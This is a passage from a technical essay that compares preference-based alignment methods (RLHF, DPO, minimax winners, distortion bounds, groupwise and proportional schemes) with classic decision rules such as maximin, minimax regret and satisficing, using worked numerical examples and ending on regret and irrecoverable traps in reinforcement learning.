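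When the reward gave partial credit for near misses, however, Clay and colleagues found that training could teach behaviour that the starting model almost never showed. This supports the objection, because comparisons may work like partial credit. Judges who prefer "tomorrow" to "next week" push the assistant towards urgency, and later versions might produce "today" and eventually "now". But each step has to appear in the samples, and the judges have to recognise it as better. Clay and colleagues could give accurate partial credit because they already knew the target.

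Researchers disagree about whether training usually gives a model new abilities or mostly makes its existing good responses more frequent. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, training that rewards only final outcomes can require exponentially many reward checks to improve significantly on the starting model. Typical cases may be easier, but a developer cannot assume that training can reach a good policy just because the set of possible texts is vast.

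The most direct evidence would be a measure of coverage, the probability that the starting model gives to high-quality responses. Researchers usually estimate it with pass@k, which checks whether at least one of k sampled answers to a prompt succeeds. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) treats success over many samples as a usable but imperfect sign of what a model can be trained to do. For the stroke call, a developer might draw 1,000 answers. If none is acceptable, the chance of an acceptable answer on any one draw is probably below 0.3 per cent, which is lower than the starting rate at which the smaller model in Clay and colleagues' experiment failed to learn.

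This test requires someone to decide whether each answer is acceptable. A program can check the final result of a mathematics problem, but a doctor has to read advice about a stroke. The claim that the class contains something good therefore rests on absolute judgements, which the developer has to collect separately for each kind of prompt. One good answer among the thousand would show that the starting model can produce a good answer, but not that the policy that wins the comparisons after training will produce one.

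## If a good alternative exists, how bad can the winner be?

Even when the class contains a good policy that training can reach, the minimax winner may be worse, because many mild preferences can outvote a smaller number of strong ones.

### A reply that most callers prefer

Suppose the helpline must send the same written reply to everyone who asks about a certain medicine. Of its callers, 65 per cent read English and 35 per cent read only Spanish. Reply X is in English. Reply Y is in Spanish, with a short English summary. With β = 5, the votes come out like this:

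| Callers | Share | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Chance of voting for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English readers | 65% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 82% |
| Spanish readers | 35% | 0 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.585 | 0.74 | 53% |

X wins about 53 per cent of comparisons, so it is the minimax winner. But it gives a third of callers nothing, and its average is just below the helpline's threshold of 0.6. Y reaches the threshold for every caller.

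The gap between the replies is 1 for a Spanish reader and 0.3 for an English reader, so the Spanish reader has more than three times as much at stake. Their preference margins are much closer, at 0.99 and 0.64. Someone who already picks the better reply almost every time cannot pick it much more often when the gap widens, so votes give too little weight to the largest stakes.

Y would do better if people voted less carefully, because their mistakes carry information about the size of each gap. At β = 2, Y wins 54 per cent of comparisons, and X overtakes it only once β passes about 3.8. If people never made mistakes, X would win 65 per cent of the votes.

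### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues measure this kind of loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility that the method achieves. For the two replies, this ratio is 0.74 / 0.585, or about 1.26. The method's distortion is the largest such ratio in any population, given unlimited votes, so a method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average utility.

The idea comes from voting theory, where the results are bleak. In the classic version voters never make mistakes, and any deterministic rule that always elects a Condorcet winner has infinite distortion. Gölz and colleagues assume instead that each person votes by the Bradley–Terry formula, with personal utilities between 0 and 1 and a β that everyone shares. The noise makes a finite guarantee possible, however many responses there are. The key quantity is

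D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below D. The minimax winner, which Munos and colleagues' Nash learning aims for, has a worst-case distortion of exactly D.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | D | Guaranteed share of the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
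| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 20% |

For large β, D is close to β/2. Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might choose the worst possible response over the best about 1 per cent of the time. That gives a β of about 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. The guarantee also holds when the policy must stay close to its starting model, but the policy is then compared with the best one that stays equally close.

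### The proof

If the logistic curve were a straight line, a win rate would depend only on the difference between two policies' average utilities, and the policy with the highest average would beat all the others. The proof works out how much the curve's bend can change this result. Let d = u(x) − u(y) be one person's utility gap, which lies between −1 and 1, and take β = 5.

1. When d is positive, the curve lies below its tangent at d = 0, which has slope β/4 = 1.25. So P(x beats y) − 1/2 is at most 1.25 · d.
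2. When d is negative, the curve lies below the straight line that joins its points at d = −1 and d = 0. That line has slope 1/(1 + e^(−β)) − 1/2 = 0.493, so P(x beats y) − 1/2 is at most 0.493 · d.
3. Since no utility is below zero, a single inequality covers both cases: P(x beats y) − 1/2 is at most 1.25 · u(x) − 0.493 · u(y).
4. Averaging over everyone gives the same inequality for the win rate and the average utilities, U(x) and U(y).
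5. Now let x be the minimax winner and y the policy with the highest average utility. The winner's win rate against y is at least 1/2, so 1.25 · U(x) − 0.493 · U(y) cannot be negative. Therefore U(x) is at least 0.39 · U(y).

The ratio of the two slopes, 1.25 / 0.493, is the factor D. For the medicine replies, this guarantees that X averages at least 0.29. The true average is twice that, because the bound must also hold for populations much worse than the helpline's callers.

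### Why no other method can promise more

One of those worse populations shows why the bound can't be improved. Suppose there are 100 possible replies, one of which is special. About 20 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from the special reply and nothing from the others. The rest get 0.1 from every ordinary reply and nothing from the special one.

With β = 5, both replies in any comparison are equally likely to win, because the minority votes for the special reply almost every time and the majority votes against it about 62 per cent of the time, which cancels out. The votes therefore give no information about which reply is special, and a method can only guess. A guess averages about 0.08, while the special reply averages 0.20. The ratio of the special reply's average to the guess's approaches 2.53 as the majority's 0.1 shrinks towards zero and the number of replies grows.

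The argument requires that each person vote only once. Someone who prefers the special reply to one ordinary reply will probably prefer it to another, so repeated votes from the same person would reveal which reply is special. Even with repeated votes, Gölz and colleagues show that the bound applies to any method that tends not to pick a response that loses to every other one, which includes most sensible voting rules, such as the minimax winner. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many votes per person would be enough to rank models by average utility. It notes that Arena's data from January 2024 held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

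How long people take to choose also provides information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model from psychology in which a larger utility gap tends to produce a faster choice, and tries to estimate the average gap from both choices and response times.

Both the response-time model and the distortion bounds make the substantial assumption that everyone shares the same β. Suppose the Spanish readers are more careful voters, with a β of 10, and Y is worth only 0.5 to them. They would vote exactly as before, but Y's average would drop to 0.565, making X the better reply.

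### Reward models and direct preference optimization

Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's votes. When people disagree, that model ranks responses by the share of comparisons each one wins against the other responses in the data, which voting theorists call the Borda score. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO ranks responses the same way.

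The result therefore depends on which responses developers happened to collect. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two groups of equal size disagree about which of two responses is better. Raising a third response's share of the data from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the ranking of the first two, even with unlimited votes.

In another of their examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. DPO favours the medium length, although both long and short summaries have a higher average utility. Medium is also the minimax winner, because it beats each of the others in 50.3 per cent of comparisons.

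Gölz and colleagues' results put RLHF's distortion at β = 5 between about 3.5 and 6.4 when there is no limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point, compared with 2.53 for the minimax winner. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis. They also note that Arena fits its scores in the same way, so the top model on the leaderboard could be much less useful on average than one ranked below it.

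A limit on drift can make RLHF far worse. Their proof uses three responses, and it is easiest to follow with numbers:

| Response | Utility for 97% of people | Utility for 3% of people | Average | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – |

The starting model gives A and B equally often and C practically never. Under the limit on drift, training can shift the model between A and B but can't make C common. The comparison data come from elsewhere, and C appears in them 200 times as often as A or B. Nearly all the comparisons involving A or B are therefore with C, and B does slightly better in these because it has a few devoted supporters. The reward model therefore scores B above A, and training moves the model to B, whose average is less than a sixth of A's. In a direct comparison, 71 per cent of people choose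 A over B, and this comparison decides the minimax winner.

Losses of this kind can grow exponentially as β rises. If developers also pair up responses in certain lopsided ways, RLHF's distortion has no limit.

Newer work makes this look less alarming. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model. They analyse a version of RLHF that cuts off extreme rewards. When the comparisons come from the starting model itself, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to β, as the minimax winner's does. A mismatch makes some extra loss unavoidable, but they describe that loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

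The exponential result is therefore mainly a warning against training on comparisons of responses the model would hardly ever give. However, the newer result matches the best possible distortion only up to a constant factor, and at a β of around 5, that factor could matter as much as the rate of growth.

### A guarantee for every group

So far, everyone has received the same policy. If the helpline knows which language each caller reads, it can send X to the English readers and Y to the Spanish readers. The average is then 0.935, compared with 0.74 when everyone receives Y.

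*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound to this situation. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can find a minimax winner for each. But a caller who reads Spanish, is a parent and is over 65 belongs to three groups and can receive only one reply. Training a separate policy for each combination of groups would be impractical, since ten overlapping groups can produce about a thousand combinations.

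The method keeps one mixture of responses for each group. When a person arrives, it blends the mixtures of all the groups that person belongs to, giving more weight to those that have been winning comparisons. It then collects one comparison from the person and updates each of those mixtures. With enough comparisons, every group's distortion is at most D, measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although small groups require more.

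The guarantee improves when a group's members want similar things. Brodkey and colleagues apply the straight-line argument to how far each person falls short of their own favourite response. If the best single policy for a group falls short of its members' favourites by 0.05 on average, the learned policy's average at β = 5 is at most about 0.08 below the best single policy's. If everyone in the group has the same favourite and the policy can choose it, there is no loss. If knowing people's groups doesn't help predict what they want, the worst case remains D.

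The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, treating the ratings as utilities. The six overlapping groups were the whole population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Each person in the training data contributed one simulated comparison, and the researchers evaluated the results on the ratings of people held out of that data.

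| Method | Distortion in the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 |
| Equal chance of each coffee | 1.12 |
| Groupwise method, with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Minimax winner for the whole population | 1.28 |

The untrained policy, which was equally likely to choose each coffee, was better for the worst-off group than either method that learned one policy for everyone. Those two methods raised average utility in the population but lowered it in several groups.

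The main test used votes without mistakes, for which D is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee. With β = 4, the groupwise method still did better, at 1.09 against 1.27. Brodkey and colleagues had seen the coffee data before and chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample, so the advantage could be smaller for groups chosen without looking at the data.

The list of groups also matters. Suppose one group covers the first two-thirds of a population, another covers the last two-thirds, and a policy serves only the middle third well. Each group has a distortion of 2, but the whole population has a distortion of 3. Adding the whole population to the list ensures that its distortion is counted too.

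### Sharing out the responses

Another way to handle disagreement is to stop looking for a single best response. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that when two responses are nearly tied, RLHF and Nash learning always give the one slightly ahead, so a tiny shift in opinion is enough to make them always give the other. The paper proposes giving each response in rough proportion to the number of people who like it best.

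Pairwise votes set an upper limit on the share of people who have a given favourite, though they don't reveal the exact share. If people vote without mistakes, anyone whose favourite is X votes for X in every comparison that includes it, so the share of such people can't exceed X's lowest win rate against any other response. Kim and colleagues' method gives each response a probability proportional to its lowest win rate.

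For the medicine replies, voting without mistakes would give X a probability of 65 per cent and Y 35 per cent. The average utility would be 0.64, better than always sending X but worse than always sending Y. A Spanish reader would still get an English reply about two times in three.

The approach lowers the win rate. Kim and colleagues tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and Nash learning won 78 and 77 per cent of comparisons with a random recommendation, but never recommended at least one film that some people liked best. At its most proportional setting, the new method gave every film a chance of being recommended equal to at least 49 per cent of its supporters' share of the group, but its win rate fell to 60 per cent. Some conflict is unavoidable, because no method can always choose a Condorcet winner and also give everybody else's favourite a chance of being chosen.

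Proportionality also doesn't measure how good a response is. If a tenth of the people judging the stroke call think the patient only needs rest, a proportional policy will sometimes tell callers to let him rest.

### Thirty-nine per cent of what?

Distortion is a relative measure, because it compares a policy with the best one in the class. On the stroke call, a method that picks the best of the three original answers has a ratio of 1 but a utility of only 0.30. A method that achieved 39 per cent of that utility would average 0.12. In the population with 100 replies, even a method that always found the special reply would average only 0.20. Similarly, the coffee result shows that each group got nearly the best mixture available to it, but doesn't show whether anybody enjoyed the coffee.

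A high ratio doesn't always mean a large loss either. If the majority in that population got 0.01 from an ordinary reply instead of 0.1, and the minority were small enough that every vote was still equally likely to go either way, the ratio would be 2.53 but the loss only about 0.015. The medicine replies have a ratio of just 1.26, but the loss from choosing the wrong one is 0.155.

The ratio also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale. In the stroke example, the best advice has three times the utility of the worst, but adding 0.60 to every utility lowers that ratio to 1.29. The third step of the proof assumes that no response has a utility below zero, so the scale has to start at the worst thing a response could do to someone. If zero meant "no help" and some responses did harm, the bound would not hold.

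The guarantee is stronger when the best policy is close to perfect. Brodkey and colleagues' second bound implies that the minimax winner falls short of a perfect average of 1 by at most D times as much as the best policy does. With β = 5 and a best policy that averages 0.90, the winner must average at least 0.75, whereas the ratio alone would guarantee only 0.36. This advantage shrinks quickly as the best policy's average falls. If the best policy averages 0.74, as Y does, the guarantee is 0.34.

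All these figures are averages, and Gölz and colleagues say that a high average is necessary for alignment but not sufficient. A policy can average 0.90 by serving nine people in ten perfectly and giving the tenth nothing. Brodkey and colleagues contrast their guarantee with work by Latham and Moharrami, who maximise average utility on the condition that protected groups receive a fixed minimum. A minimum of 0.6 for each language group would rule out X, whatever its win rate, and allow Y.

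## What do maximin and minimax regret leave out?

Distortion compares a policy with the best one in its class. In the 1950s decision theorists had to choose a similar standard for a simpler problem, in which one person must act once without knowing what the world is like. In their terms, each option is an act and each way the world might turn out is a state. A decision under ignorance is one in which the chooser cannot say how likely the states are.

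The statistician Abraham Wald favoured maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst outcome is best. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) counted losses instead of payoffs, so his version minimises the greatest expected loss. He thought the rule generally reasonable when nobody knows the probabilities of the states, and he needed it to prove other theorems.

In 1951, Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, the rule of choosing the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. An act's regret in a given state is its shortfall from the best available act in that state. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) prefers the word "loss", because "regret" sounds emotional and the chooser may never find out how large the mistake was.

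Write w(c, s) for the payoff of act c in state s. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, gives formal definitions that amount to this:

maximin: choose the c with the largest value of [min over s of w(c, s)]

minimax regret: choose the c with the smallest value of max over s of [(max over d of w(d, s)) − w(c, s)]

In the second formula, d ranges over every available act, so an act's regret, unlike its worst payoff, depends on which other acts are available.

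### A farmer with two crops

Suppose a farmer new to a valley with no weather records must plant either crop a or crop b. The payoffs are utilities, on a wider scale than the helpline's 0 to 1. In a wet year the river may flood and wreck the farmhouse, which lowers the payoff by 100 whichever crop the farmer planted.

| Crop | Dry year | Wet year | Wet year with flood | Worst payoff, no flood | Worst payoff, flood | Largest regret, either way |
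|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 | 5 |
| b | 4 | 5 | −95 | 4 | −95 | 6 |

If we ignore the flood for now, the farmer plants b under maximin, because b yields at least 4. Under minimax regret, the farmer plants a, because they would forgo 5 by planting a in a wet year but 6 by planting b in a dry year.

Now suppose every wet year brings the flood. Each crop's wet-year payoff falls by the same 100, so every regret stays the same, as it did when all the helpline's answers shifted together. The farmer still plants a and is still sure to finish within 5 of the best choice, but the farm may end the year at −100.

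Maximin does reflect the flood, since the best guaranteed payoff drops from 4 to −95. But a farmer who follows it still plants b, the less bad of two ruinous choices, and somebody who is told only to plant b won't learn that both are ruinous.

Regrets can look mild in more realistic cases too. Hansson's *Decision Theory* (1994) compares three ways to store nuclear waste. If people later dig into the store, the three methods have utilities of −100, −900 and −110. Minimax regret selects the method at −110, because in every state its utility is within 20 of the best method's. Maximin selects the method at −100. Neither rule tests whether any of the methods is safe enough to use.

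Regret measures something absolute when the best available payoff is the same in every state. An act's regret is then that constant minus the act's own payoff, so maximin and minimax regret agree. Savage reports that Wald regarded such problems as typical. When a statistician estimates an unknown quantity, for example, the right answer always has zero loss, so the largest regret is also the largest loss. The farmer's problem is different because the best available payoff is 10 in a dry year and −95 in a flood.

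Both rules also ignore how likely each state is. Savage imagines an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, a chooser who may randomise should toss a fair coin to decide whether to take the bet, although almost anyone would have been happy to bet against obsolescence. Maximin rules out betting on either side.

### Losses that nobody can avoid

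The main argument for minimax regret is that a flood the farmer cannot affect should not influence which crop to plant. Suppose the disaster instead comes in the dry year, so that a drought costs the farmer 100 whichever crop is planted. Crop a then pays −90 or 0 and crop b pays −96 or 5, so under maximin the farmer switches from b to a, even though neither crop has become better or worse relative to the other in any year. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) use the name "bonus invariance" for the principle that such a bonus or penalty should not change the decision. Minimax regret satisfies this principle, but maximin does not.

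A related complaint is that maximin can make evidence worthless. In an example from Savage, a person owns a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1. Using it yields 1 if it is sound and an injury worth −10 if it is defective. Suppose a free test gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. If the ladder is defective, following the test yields −1.45 on average, which is worse than the certain −1 from buying a new one. Under maximin, the person therefore throws the ladder away whatever the test shows. Minimax regret favours following the test, because its largest expected regret is 0.45, compared with 2 for always throwing the ladder away.

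In *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, the economist Charles Manski finds the same problem in medicine. Suppose a health planner knows that an old treatment succeeds 60 per cent of the time and has trial results for a new one. Any rule that adopts the new treatment after some trial results will sometimes adopt it when it is worse, so the rule's lowest expected success rate is below 60 per cent. Maximin therefore keeps the old treatment even if all 100 patients in the trial recover. If the new treatment's success rate could be anything, minimax regret comes close to the obvious policy of using whichever treatment has done better.

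Manski sees this as a reason to prefer minimax regret in public policy. It keeps the planner as close as possible to the best choice in every state, without using probabilities or basing the decision only on the worst state. But he notes that, like maximin, it leads to a rule that ignores the data when patients differ on a continuous measurement and the planner assumes nothing about how patients with different measurements resemble each other.

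Savage defends minimax regret more modestly than Manski does. He finds the rule attractive when the largest regret it allows is small compared with what other serious options put at risk, and he imagines telling a sceptic that "the most I can lose" is that amount. By "lose" he means fall short of the best result possible in the circumstances, so the total a player pays can be larger. In one of his examples, a player guesses whether the odd coin among three is a penny or a dime. Whatever the guess, the player pays a tax of 10 if it is a penny and receives 20 if it is a dime. Looking at one coin costs 1 and a wrong guess costs 8. The best plan under minimax regret is to look at a random coin and guess that the odd coin is the other kind, which is wrong a third of the time. The expected loss in Savage's sense is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67, but a player whose odd coin is a penny pays about 13.67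 on average, and 19 after a wrong guess.

Savage is right to leave the tax out when the player is choosing a guess. Under maximin the player would always say "penny" without looking, just because the tax makes the penny states the worst ones. But the tax matters a great deal when the player is deciding whether to play at all. So the argument for regret holds as long as the chooser has to pick one of the acts on offer.

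### States that are worse whatever one does

A firm's best possible payoff in a recession may be lower than its worst possible payoff in a boom. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, examine what the standard axioms imply in such cases. Suppose the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1 in a recession and 10, 20 and 25 in a boom. One plan pays 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom, and another pays 1 in a recession and 10 in a boom. Under maximin the firm chooses the second plan, giving up 10 in a boom to gain 1 in a recession, and no possible boom payoff would change that choice.

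Maximin has a well-known axiomatic justification. The mathematician John Milnor set out the approach in *Games Against Nature* (1951), and Puppe and Schlag examine the version he published in 1954. One axiom, symmetry, requires that swapping the labels of two states not affect the choice. This axiom is important to the justification because it forces the chooser to treat a payoff of 10 the same way in either state. When no payoff can occur in both a recession and a boom, symmetry never applies. Puppe and Schlag show that the firm could then satisfy all of Milnor's axioms while ignoring recessions and looking only at its worst boom payoff, which would favour the first plan. The axioms for minimax regret have the same gap.

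Both rules regain their justification if the ranges overlap, meaning that the best possible outcome in each state beats the worst possible outcome in every other. (Puppe and Schlag also add an axiom about mixing acts.) They mention insurance and an outside option that does not depend on the state as common sources of overlap. Flood insurance could let the farmer do better in a wet year than the worst crop does in a dry one. Without such overlap, the axioms do not justify giving the flood the highest or the lowest priority.

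Their pricing example shows that maximin can fail to guide a choice when one possible state is hopeless. A firm with a unit cost of 1 faces one customer who will pay up to 4, and does not know which whole-number price a rival will set. If the rival gives its product away, the firm cannot make a profit at any price. Every price from 1 to 4 therefore has a worst-case profit of zero, and maximin ranks them equally. Minimax regret selects a price of 3, which never earns more than a half less than the best profit available.

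### A third crop

In 1954 Herman Chernoff raised the best-known objection to minimax regret, which is that adding an option can reverse the choice between two others even when the new option isn't chosen. Suppose there is no flood, and a merchant offers the farmer crop c, which pays 0 in a dry year and 12 in a wet one. The best wet-year payoff rises from 5 to 12. The largest regrets are now 12 for a, 7 for b and 10 for c, so the farmer switches from a to b. Savage compares this to a shopper who buys a duck instead of a chicken because the butcher turns out to have geese.

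Even odder, minimax regret can select a crop that the farmer would reject in a pairwise comparison with either of the others. If only a and b are available, the farmer plants a. If only b and c are available, the farmer plants c, because its largest regret is 4 and b's is 7. Yet when all three are available, the farmer plants b. Under maximin, the farmer plants b whether or not c is available.

Decision theorists call this menu dependence, where the menu is the set of available acts. A farmer who can split the field avoids it in this example, because planting 5/11 of the field with a and 6/11 with c then gives the lowest possible largest regret. But Savage shows that reversals can occur even when the field can be split. Suppose one crop pays 10 in a dry year and 0 in a wet year, a second pays 8 and 6, and a third pays 5 and 8. The farmer plants only the second, whose regret is 2 in either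 year. If a fourth crop that pays −5 and 13 becomes available, the farmer plants only the third.

Under minimax regret, a new act can change the ranking of the old ones only if it is strictly the best act in some state. This condition is one of the economist Jörg Stoye's axioms for minimax regret, which *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) sets out and adapts. Crop c meets the condition in wet years. A crop that paid 3 or 4 would not, so offering it would leave the ranking unchanged.

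Under another axiom, the chance that a third act will replace whatever the chooser picks should not affect the choice. Minimax regret satisfies this axiom, but maximin can violate it, as it did when a drought the farmer could not prevent changed the choice of crop. So each rule satisfies one attractive consistency requirement but not another.

In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye (2011) treats reversals of this kind as the observable sign that a person sees the situation as ambiguous. A farmer who thought dry and wet years equally likely would expect 5 from a, 4.5 from b and 6 from c, so would switch from a to c when c became available, and never to b.

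### Is menu dependence a mistake?

Savage accepts that the reversal would be absurd if minimax regret were meant to find the best act, but he says nobody he knows claims that it does. People use it as a rule of thumb when they have no usable probabilities and so cannot say what "best" means. A chooser whose preferences never reversed, and who met Savage's other requirements, would in effect already have probabilities. He adds that menu dependence looks natural in a group. For example, a committee about to order chicken for a banquet might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck.

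Another defence is that the menu can be evidence about the weather. If the merchant stocks c, which only does well in wet years, perhaps the merchant knows that wet years are common here. Switching from a to b would then be sensible, because b does better than a in a wet year. But minimax regret produces the same switch even when the farmer knows that the merchant stocked c by accident. If the menu is evidence about the weather, it would be better for the farmer to use it to revise their view of how likely each kind of year is.

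It may also be impossible to avoid every oddity at once. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that five plausible conditions cannot all hold. The proof fits the farmer's case:

1. One crop pays 2 in a dry year and 1 in a wet year, and another pays 1 and 2. If the farmer has no reason to think either year more likely, neither crop should be preferred.
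2. Divide wet years into those with a wet spring and those with a wet autumn. The crops now pay 2, 1, 1 and 1, 2, 2. A finer description of the same weather should not matter, so the farmer is still indifferent.
3. Add a third crop that pays 2, 2, 1. A new option should not affect the ranking of the old ones, so the farmer is still indifferent between the first two.
4. The second and third crops differ only in that a dry year and a wet autumn have swapped payoffs, so the farmer should be indifferent between them as well.
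5. The farmer must then be indifferent between the first crop and the third. But the third does at least as well in every state and better in a wet spring, so the farmer should prefer it.

Any rule has to give up at least one of these steps. A farmer using maximin gives up the last one, because the first and third crops both have a worst payoff of 1. Gustafsson notes that minimax regret violates both the condition behind the last step and menu independence. These violations count against it, but he does not list bonus invariance, which maximin violates, among them. Menu dependence is therefore a real drawback of minimax regret, but probably not enough to reject it. It does mean that whether an act has the smallest largest regret can change with the menu, even if the act stays the same.

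### Running faster than the slowest hunter

Regret measures the distance from the best act. Gulko and Leung propose maximin safety, which instead measures the distance from the worst. An act's safety in a state is its payoff minus the lowest payoff that any available act gives in that state. The rule is to choose the act whose smallest safety across states is largest.

In their example, a group of hunters is running from a bear towards a bend, and the road beyond it may be wet or dry. The table gives the distance each pace covers and its lead over the slowest pace.

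| Pace | Distance, wet | Distance, dry | Lead, wet | Lead, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 1 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Hustle | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Jog | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If everyone either sprints or hustles, each pace is the slower one on one kind of road, so both have a safety of zero. Once somebody jogs, a hunter who hustles is ahead of someone on either road, and hustling becomes the unique choice. Nobody following the rule would jog, because jogging is worse than hustling on both roads, yet adding it as an option decides between the other two paces. Adding an option that is worse than another on both roads never changes which choice minimax regret recommends.

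Gulko and Leung cite an experiment in which 36 per cent of 106 people gave up six dollars for a good pen. When an unattractive second pen, which marketers call a decoy, was also on offer, 46 per cent of another 115 people took the good one. The result is evidence that people judge an option partly by the other options available, but not that they should.

Despite its name, maximin safety does not show that anyone is safe. If mud brought every hunter closer to the bear by the same amount, their leads over the slowest hunter would stay the same. A relative rule is right when there is one bear that eats one hunter, because a hunter then only needs a lead over the slowest. If there is a bear for each hunter, only their distance from the bears matters.

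Gulko and Leung also show that all three rules share one formula. Each rule subtracts an anchor for each state from an act's payoff in that state, finds the act's smallest result, and chooses the act for which that result is largest. For maximin, the anchor is zero. For minimax regret, it is the best payoff on the menu in that state, and for maximin safety, it is the worst. They suggest other anchors as well, such as the average or the median. The anchor could also be a payoff that the chooser needs in that state, set without looking at the menu. An act whose smallest result is zero or more would then be good enough in every state.

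### Starting from a level

In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, built a theory of choice on such a level. He argued that people and organisations seldom have the time or knowledge to find the best option, so they satisfice, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". They decide what would be good enough, look at options one after another, and take the first that qualifies. Someone selling a house might settle on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it.

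Suppose the farmer's family needs a payoff of at least 3 in any year. Without the flood, b qualifies and a does not. Offering c as well does not change either result. With the flood, neither a nor b qualifies. Maximin and minimax regret cannot give that result, because each always selects an option.

Which crops qualify now depends on the level. If the family needed only 0, then a, b and c would all qualify, and the farmer would plant whichever came up first. If it needed 5, none would. The theory of satisficing does not by itself determine which level is right. Savage makes a similar complaint about Jacob Wolfowitz's suggestion that a person might disregard any loss of income smaller than some minor amount. Savage thinks the choice of that amount would be "not only personal, but ill defined as well", and points out that someone who repeatedly accepted such losses could end up accepting a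 loss of any size. A level that comes from outside the decision, such as the food a family needs or the helpline's threshold of 0.6, is easier to defend, but somebody still has to set it, and that person may not be the one who suffers if it is too low.

Simon let the aspiration level rise when good options are easy to find and fall when the search goes badly. This is realistic, and it keeps the chooser from searching forever. But if the level keeps falling until an option qualifies, that option is the best one found, so the absolute standard has become a relative one.

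The alternative is to keep the required level fixed and look for more options. Hansson describes a study by Henry Mintzberg and colleagues of 25 decisions in organisations, in which people who found no acceptable solution typically went back to look for or design new ones. Hansson distinguishes three responses to a list of options that may be incomplete. For nuclear waste, these are to bury it by the best known method, store it temporarily while looking for a better one, or bury it in a way that lets later generations dig it up again. Serious drawbacks in every known method are a reason not to settle the matter now. Waiting is a poor choice if the problem grows worse with time, if searching is expensive, or if people are likely to abandon the search once the decision is less urgent. The farmer can spend the winter looking for land above the flood line, but will have to plant something by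 spring.

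## What does low regret say about an agent that learns?

An agent that learns by trial and error makes many choices, and an early one can ruin all the later ones. A farmer who picks between two crops doesn't face this problem, because he chooses only once and neither crop can cause a flood. Whether the agent's regret includes the damage from an early choice depends on where the comparison with better policies begins.

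In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Assume for now that every reward lies between 0 and 1. The agent's cumulative regret over T steps compares its total reward with that of the best policy in a comparison class, when both begin in the same state:

regret(T) = (highest expected total reward of any policy in the class) − (the agent's expected total reward)

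A learner cannot avoid some regret, because it has to find out what works. Researchers call it a no-regret agent if its average regret per step, regret(T)/T, approaches zero as T grows. In the long run, such an agent earns about as much per step as the best policy in the class, or more.

### One mistake, three amounts of regret

Suppose a warehouse robot runs for 1,000 steps and turns right at the first junction. It earns 0 for that step and falls into a pit, where it earns 0 on every later step whatever it does. Turning left would have earned 1 and led to a route where the robot could earn 1 on every later step. The pit is a trap, a state from which the robot can never recover the lost value.

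| Where the comparison takes place | Best policy earns | Robot earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, with each on its own path | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| At each place the robot reaches | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| From inside the pit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row compares the robot at every step with the best policy starting from the same position. That policy would have earned 1 at the junction, but in the pit it can do no better than the robot. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, point out that several well-known guarantees in reinforcement learning use this kind of comparison. Under it, even a fatal error adds at most 1 to the total regret, so an agent that destroys itself immediately counts as a success.

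Once the robot is in the pit, its regret no longer includes the loss from being there, just as the farmer's regret did not include the loss in the flood year. But the robot caused its own loss by driving into the pit, whereas the farmer could not have prevented the flood.

### Why theorists give up the starting point

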